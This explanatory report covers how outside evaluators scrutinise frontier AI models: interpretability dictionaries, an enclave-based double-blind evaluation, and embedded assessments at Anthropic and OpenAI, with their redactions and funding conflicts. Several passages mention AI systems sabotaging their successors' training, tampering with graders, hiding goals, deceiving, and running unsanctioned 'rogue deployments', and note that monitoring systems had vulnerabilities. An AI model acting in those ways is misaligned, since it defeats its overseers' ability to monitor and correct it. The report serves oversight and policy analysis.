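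A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

```
activation  ≈  b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + f16384·d16384
```

In a small model, each activation might be a list of 2,304 numbers. Each d is a fixed list of the same length, called a feature, and b is a constant. The strengths f change with each word, and training forces nearly all of them to be zero. If only 70 are nonzero for a given word, a person can look up those 70 features and see, for instance, that one usually appears in text about money and another in apologies.

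Google DeepMind published a set of these dictionaries, Gemma Scope, in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The set contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. To build it, the company used about 15% as much computing power as it had used to train the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2. A second edition in December 2025 covered the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights.

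Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up such features, read the passages that activate them most strongly, and see what happens when they turn one up or down. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023, and a one-year grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund paid for much of the early work. The site's code has been open source since 2025. That year, Anthropic released software for tracing how features influence one another, and Neuronpedia hosted its interface.

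The website therefore began independently, but its most valuable contents come from AI companies, which decide which models get a dictionary. A nonprofit could not easily build one for a model hundreds of times the size of the ones Google chose, and it's unclear whether it should try. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a plain probe at recognising harmful requests, and they moved some of their effort elsewhere. Features are useful for exploring a model without knowing what to look for, but an auditor with a specific question, such as whether a reply is a lie, may do better with a probe trained on labelled examples.

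### How much open-weight models reveal about closed ones

NDIF, Neuronpedia and most academic studies of internals depend on open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. They are good stand-ins by one measure, which is how far they trail closed models in ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

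The true gap is wider, since Raschka compares only public models and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The models NDIF can study in practice are also older than those at the top of Raschka's list. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and Ergo is nearly three times its size.

Even a gap of zero in ability scores would be weak evidence that two models have the same flaws. An ability score measures how many tasks a model can do, and two models can reach the same score after training on different data, with graders that reward different habits. Whether a model is open or closed isn't a good guide to its flaws either, since the open-weight Kimi K2 and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro got similarly high scores for misaligned behaviour in Petri's launch study.

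Findings about a model's internals transfer to other models even less directly. The 16,384 numbers in a Llama activation have no fixed meaning outside Llama, so an auditor can't apply a probe trained on them to Claude. Someone has to train a new probe on Claude's activations, which only Anthropic can provide.

Knowledge about methods does transfer to closed models. If a lie detector fails on an open-weight model whose lies the researchers planted themselves, nobody should trust it on a closed model whose lies are unknown. Success on the open-weight model is weaker evidence, because the closed model may have learned to deceive in some other way. Open-weight research can also show that something is possible. After FAR.AI's experiment, a company can hardly claim that reading the transcripts is always enough to expose a hidden goal.

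Open weights also don't reveal where a flaw came from. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its training data was put together. A Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of its national model, so a researcher could trace a flaw in that model to the text that caused it. An outsider who suspects that training rewarded false answers in Claude, GPT or Gemini still has to ask the company.

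### The AVERI and Google DeepMind pilot

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its ordinary interface sends the company every question. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise and hope nobody makes a mistake. If the company gave the evaluator the weights instead, it would risk losing its most valuable property. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a way to avoid both problems, which they tried on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

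The method uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a second, temporary key. It also produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running, and each party sends nothing unless this matches the fingerprint it expects. In the pilot, the enclave combined an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's own cloud.

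Encryption isn't enough, because each side also has to supply code that it may want to keep secret, and secret code could leak the other side's data. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets each side show its code with some parts blacked out. Those parts may use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send anything over a network. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it.

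MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed from its AILuminate safety test. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, which normally promotes audits without conducting them, handled the prompts and graded the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

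| | AVERI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Encrypted prompts | Encrypted weights and the code to run the model |
| Learned | The model's replies | AVERI's confidential report on the results |
| Was not meant to see | The weights | The prompts and replies |

As MINT Research points out, nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how well Gemini performed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also a low-risk choice for Google, because it was the cheapest model in its family and had been generally available for over a year.

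NVIDIA measured less than 5% computing overhead from the encryption. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing, but they give no figure for that work. AVERI took no payment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with years of support, and lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among PySyft's early funders. OpenMined had tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, but only on GPT-2, an old public model, and five questions from a public dataset.

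Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write for Google that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That slightly overstates the protection. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire against them, but here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Its services signed and checked the fingerprint. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm that its fingerprint is right. Trask and colleagues disclose all these weaknesses, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The arrangement is still a real improvement on a promise not to look, because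 Google would have had to go to some trouble to cheat.

The name "double-blind" may also mislead readers who know it from medicine, where patients don't know which treatment they are getting. In the pilot, the model received every prompt and could still detect signs of a test. Hiding the questions from Google stops the company from training future models on them, but doesn't make the scenarios more realistic.

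### Whether an enclave could test activations

Trask and colleagues list reading and altering activations among the tests that evaluators have needed the weights to run. They tried neither in the pilot, but an enclave could in principle run both.

To look for lies, for example, an evaluator could send the enclave labelled transcripts and a program for training a probe. The enclave would run the model on the transcripts, train the probe on the activations, and test it on held-out transcripts. It would then release two numbers: the share of lies the probe caught and the share of honest replies it wrongly flagged. The enclave would keep the transcripts hidden from the company and the activations hidden from the evaluator.

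An enclave could also help with the dishonest developer in Goyal and colleagues' simulation, who sends an auditor responses to inputs other than the ones the auditor submitted. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that lets users verify that the model they are talking to passed an audit. A company using such a system could not easily show the auditor a well-behaved model and sell a different one.

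The company would first have to let the evaluator's code reach each layer of the model, which it has no reason to do in a commercial system built to serve customers. Size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on a single chip, but the largest frontier models have trillions of weights and would need many enclaves with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues name this multi-enclave setup as their next step.

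The hardest problem may be that researchers work by trial and error. With NNsight, they look at one layer, notice something odd and try another, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. In the enclave, both sides must approve every new program, and the company will want to release only small results, because many activations could reveal how the model works. These restrictions suit a fixed test much better than an open-ended search. Researchers could develop the test on open-weight models through NDIF, publish the code so that companies can review it once, and run it on closed models with fresh private transcripts. For an open-ended search, the evaluator would probably have to work inside the company, as Goodfire has agreed to do at OpenAI.

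## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few of them work on company premises, with access to unreleased models and internal records. METR, which has gone furthest, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't verify much of that conclusion.

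### Short tests before release

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, had received early checkpoints of its 2025 model o3 as well as the final release candidates.

Evaluators need enough time as well as the right model. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short period with simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably bring out better performance. Underestimating a model's abilities in this way nearly always makes it look safer than it is. If a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks with well-designed tools, but the evaluator only has time to get it to 45%, the published figure will be 45%. People who misuse the model after release will have months to reach 60%.

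Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes problems that more time with the finished model would not solve. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when it raises an alarm. Apollo Research points out that the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face example is hard to dispute.

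### METR's reviews of company evidence

In 2023, METR ran its early tests under non-disclosure agreements and without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed. Its access then grew in stages. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

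For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing.

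In the same month, METR publicly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, a mistake that would move the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points. Finally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate research fully.

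METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. METR then published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and advised people to read the first. This is good practice, because if a company can fix its mistakes before anyone sees them, readers will think it was more careful than it was.

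### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access.

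The team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic supplies their computers and workspace. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow.

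Anthropic says it made the arrangement because it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished material and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

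Using equipment on the company's premises also reduces the risk that attackers will steal its secrets from outside evaluators. A group that held several companies' secrets on its own computers would be a very attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The November assessment of research acceleration

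AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. If this makes research much faster, a company may train a dangerous model before anyone has worked out how to test or control it. METR tried to measure how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, and ended on 29 October. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

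METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on tasks with a clear goal about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did during the earlier period.

The statistical uncertainty ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, but the analyst's choices affect the estimate at least as much. METR tried other reasonable methods and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

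METR is even less certain about AI's contribution. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The rest could come from factors such as more staff or computing power, which METR thinks probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Separating the causes is hard even with internal data, because they tend to grow together when a company is doing well.

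METR published a second document on the same day, reviewing what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's public Risk Report had put the speed-up from AI at well above zero but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the company had passed 2 overall. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

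In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was literally compatible with its private estimate, so an outsider who read only the statement would have had no reason to question it. METR could see that the company was much closer to that threshold than the statement suggested. This is the clearest benefit so far of letting METR read internal documents, and it required no new software.

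### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR describes every redaction that mattered for its conclusions, either in that table or at the relevant place in the text, although it found some hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

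For example, an assessment might rely on benchmark trends, a staff survey and an internal experiment. The evaluator might be allowed to discuss the trends in full and the survey in outline, but to say only that the experiment exists. Such a table would show readers that they can't see part of the evidence. If the evaluator added that the conclusion would change without the experiment, readers would also know that it depends on evidence they can't check, though they still couldn't tell whether the experiment was any good.

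The redactions matter more than usual because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. METR's result depends on judgement, which makes it harder to accept than a redacted measurement from a reliable instrument. Readers who would have judged the evidence differently can't find out how that would change the result.

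Anthropic has a serious reason for the redaction. A competitor that learned how Anthropic doubled its pace might do the same, so the redaction may prevent the kind of race that worries METR. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from secrecy, and it decides what is secret. METR's right to disclose that something important is missing makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret, but it doesn't let anyone overrule Anthropic.

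### The Commons committee's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide the complete text of the METR safety report by 4 December or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

On the day of the deadline, Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not hand over the unredacted text or the missing information. White gave the same general reason for all the redactions and did not explain individual ones, but conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others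 to verify METR's work."

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material unpublished, but said this did not justify refusing to show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. White's stated reason concerns what competitors would do with the information, and a committee of MPs isn't developing a competing model. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let a few members or a technical adviser read the document in a secure room. Commons committees have a formal power to call for papers, though it would be hard to enforce against a US-based company. For now the committee depends on Anthropic's goodwill, as METR does.

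### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field and Anthropic had made its own pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of each assignment, and Apollo Research and Transluce have published some of their own terms.

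| Assessor | Scope and length | Access | Staff interviews | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff, subject to an attestation rule | Two public reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence |
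| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in principle | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not in the listed access | Publishes independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts | Not in the listed access | A public report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
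| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publishes findings as the work proceeds |

These terms give outsiders access they have rarely had. METR will be able to look at a training run and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, told critics that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

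The evaluators still have far less access than employees, as Transluce acknowledges. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any additional access Transluce requests during the pilot. Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

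Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle. The committee is formally independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. If an internal model behaved badly, the public would depend on the committee to act and might never learn about the problem.

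### The attestation rule and the dismissed researchers

Employees often know things that aren't in any file, such as which tests nobody trusts or why a team ignored a warning. According to Apollo Research's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the evaluators can't publish something they learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, the evaluators may disclose that and explain how it limits their conclusions.

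Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo Research had access to the logs, it could look for the gap and, if it found one, publish on that basis. Without access, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI could confirm the story, correct it or refuse to comment. If it refused, readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

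Asking for a formal statement is sensible because one engineer may be wrong about what happened, and the company can later be held to the statement. But to request it, Apollo Research has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the engineer. OpenAI also pre-approves the employees whom the assessors may talk to. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved.

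Employees had reason to be careful before the pilots began. TechCrunch reported on 8 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The accusation doesn't establish what they shared or whether they were wrong to share it. Companies are entitled to protect their secrets, and no evaluator could work inside one that let staff pass documents to outsiders at will. But OpenAI employees who want to tell an evaluator about a problem now have to consider that three colleagues were dismissed for allegedly sharing information with one.

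A better rule would let any employee talk to an embedded evaluator in confidence, but require the evaluator to corroborate what the employee said before publishing it. This would keep most of the protection against mistaken claims while letting employees tell the evaluator where to look, which is often the most valuable thing an employee can provide.

### The dispute over Apollo Research's scope

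In its announcement, OpenAI assigned Apollo Research all four of the claims about scheming that Apollo thinks a developer should be able to make. These claims cover training, testing, internal use and detectability. In early December, Apollo publicly described a much narrower scope, limited to one part of one model's training.

Training a frontier model involves several stages, and a behavior learned in one can survive or grow in the next. An evaluator who examined one stage and found no reward for subversion could report that finding, but could not conclude that the model's training as a whole was free of it. The narrow reading would also leave out most of the evidence about internal use. OpenAI's announcement promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, which leaves a lot to be settled later. OpenAI had said in November that it expected to deepen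 its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo Research could at least raise the problem in public because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, outsiders would probably have assumed that the work matched the November announcement.

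### Goodfire's different role

Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose work is mainly for OpenAI. Its researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right. It may well be the most immediately useful of the pilots, because people who can fix a problem will hear about it first. But a specialist who helps to debug a training run is poorly placed to judge afterwards whether the run was safe, just as accountants are poorly placed to audit books they helped to prepare. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, believing it could do more good by not selling.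 If so, Goodfire has given up a great deal of money to stay separate. The report also shows how easily an AI company could try to acquire an organisation that examines it, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo.

### Whether an unwelcome critic could stay

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI pilots because the assessors are credible, the questions are worth asking and the company ran them voluntarily, but he thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had both joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but no law required either company to give them access.

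Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, is too close to Anthropic socially to count as independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges considers the comparison with bank supervision especially misleading. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their report, whereas METR's six people can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants them.

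Gyges wrote in September, a month before Anthropic announced that it would not veto METR's publications. That commitment and METR's record each answer part of the criticism. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and received much more access in October. It also criticised OpenAI. One METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and METR reported on the tests in October. They found new vulnerabilities and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and has agreed in principle to another round of tests.

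Neither company has punished METR for finding fault. But in both of its 2026 reviews of the risk from automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk from the models in question was low. A company can easily tolerate criticism of its survey methods when the critic agrees that its product is safe enough. It would be harder to accept an evaluator's conclusion, a month before a release worth billions of dollars, that the company should stop using its best model, and nobody knows how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond.

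An evaluator may also feel pressure well before anyone threatens to withdraw access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better terms in the second. This may not change what it writes, but readers can't be sure. An advance commitment from OpenAI to the second assessment could have avoided the problem.

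A contract could fix some of this by guaranteeing access for a set period, requiring notice before either side ends it, and letting the evaluator publish the reason. Ending METR's access would then be slower and more public, though METR would still lack the powers of a bank examiner. Only a law could take the decision away from the companies altogether, as audit bills such as Illinois's SB 315 aim to do.

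### Open tools inside a company

Access and software solve different problems. METR needed documents and interviews to discover that Anthropic's public wording lagged behind its private estimate, and Docent or Inspect would not have helped much. Software matters more for a large training run. Even with permission to read every transcript in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR could miss nearly everything without software to help analyze them.

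If the run produced 10 million transcripts and the model tampered with its grader in 1,000 of them, a random sample of 5,000 would contain half a case on average. OpenAI has asked METR to look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed, so METR can't rely on the transcripts those monitors flagged. It needs software, such as Docent, that can search all the transcripts.

OpenAI has such software of its own, but an evaluator who uses only the company's tools may miss the same things they do. If OpenAI's monitor doesn't detect some kind of tampering, a search built on the same model and instructions may overlook it too. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, which gives it a second way to check the same records. A tool that many people have already used on open-weight models also saves time, which is scarce in a six-week pilot.

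Running outside code can expose an AI company to hidden backdoors like the one found in the xz compression software. OpenAI will reasonably want to inspect any program that reads its training records, which is much easier when the source code is public.

Openness helps the public in a more limited way. Transluce could publish the exact questions it asked, the instructions it gave to the model that read the transcripts, and that model's error rate on a public set of examples. Other researchers could then run the same procedure on an open-weight model and see whether the procedure flags harmless behaviour or misses obvious cheating. They still could not check Transluce's results on OpenAI's transcripts, because those transcripts are private.

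Outsiders can therefore repeat more of some results than others, depending on the subject. Anyone can use public benchmark scores to estimate how fast released models are improving, which gives a rough check on part of METR's work at Anthropic. Nobody outside can check METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, because it depends on interviews and internal data. In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce is allowed to publish only about released models, which outsiders can already test through the public interface, though without the raw reasoning. The restriction excludes unreleased models, for which the public most needs evaluators with inside access.

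Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Tests that rely on private evidence would have to be repeated inside the company. METR could leave its analysis code and a fixed copy of the data at Anthropic, and a second group, chosen by neither of them, could rerun the calculation and try other assumptions. That group could then publish a single number and whether it agreed with METR, without revealing anything that would help a competitor. Anthropic is already in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, so it has candidates. The second group would need to be free to disagree with either METR or Anthropic.

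## The AI Evaluator Forum: who funds the evaluators and how independence is defined

METR can criticise Anthropic more freely because Anthropic doesn't pay its salaries. But nonprofit evaluators still need funding, and most of it comes from foundations and wealthy individuals, some of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has tried to define how independent an evaluator needs to be. Its standard, AEF-1, mainly guards against control by the company whose AI is being tested. It is much weaker on conflicts of interest involving donors who own shares in AI companies, staff who have just left such a company or hope to join one, and evaluators who want to be invited back.

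### The forum and its letter

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum launched with speakers from Transluce, METR, AVERI, SecureBio and RAND, a US policy research institute. In December 2025 it published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR has since applied the standard in its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce has applied it in its mental health evaluation.

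In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Transluce, AVERI, FAR.AI and Meridian Labs. They ask for at least five conditions:

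- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control;
- each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree;
- evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit, and can speak directly to the company's board;
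- companies do not retaliate, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding after an unflattering report;
- evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published two and a half weeks before the letter, shows why the first condition covers more than money. The agreement was unpaid, but METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. Some editing is unsurprising because the summary was for Anthropic's own report on the model, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. The terms for METR's November assessment were better because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

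### What AEF-1 requires

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes several of AEF-1's provisions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the second of his two critical essays about the forum. According to the essay, section 2.2 says that the company whose system is being tested must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

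Section 2.3 requires each evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce's policy, written to meet this requirement, bars it from accepting money that would give a funder editorial control or put any subject off limits. Transluce may accept payment from an AI developer for an evaluation, but it must disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, may not evaluate that developer's systems. A financial interest held by a spouse, partner or dependent counts too. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers.

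METR also uses AEF-1 but has never accepted money from an AI company. The standard therefore seems to allow quite different rules on payment, so even when an evaluation meets AEF-1, readers have to check the disclosures to find out who paid for it.

### METR's and Transluce's donors

METR's August 2026 funding update reports about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than six times what Transluce hoped to raise for a year. METR's listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The long and varied list of supporters is reassuring, but it gives no amounts. One donor could have promised most of the $71 million, which would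 make METR far less secure than the list suggests.

METR's ban on donations from frontier AI company employees also covers gifts made at their direction. But METR still relies on these companies for free use of their models. If it had to pay, part of its donors' money would go to the companies it tests. Free use leaves more money for staff, but a company could end it even without control over METR's funds.

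Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. These donors are usually richer when their company does well, and losing nearly a third of its revenue would hurt Transluce badly. However, a junior engineer's gift gives Anthropic's management no formal power over Transluce, and employees may well donate because they worry about what their employer is building. The number of donors also matters, because an angry donor could do much more damage if they had supplied most of the 32% than if they were one of forty.

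The published percentages may also understate the connection. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic in June and donated part of a large holding of Anthropic shares in July would not count.

Transluce now has to assess OpenAI's deception tests after receiving five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. An OpenAI executive who disliked the report could call it biased in favour of a competitor. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose money from competitors' employees too, so readers have the figures they need to consider that complaint.

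### Epoch AI's largest donor

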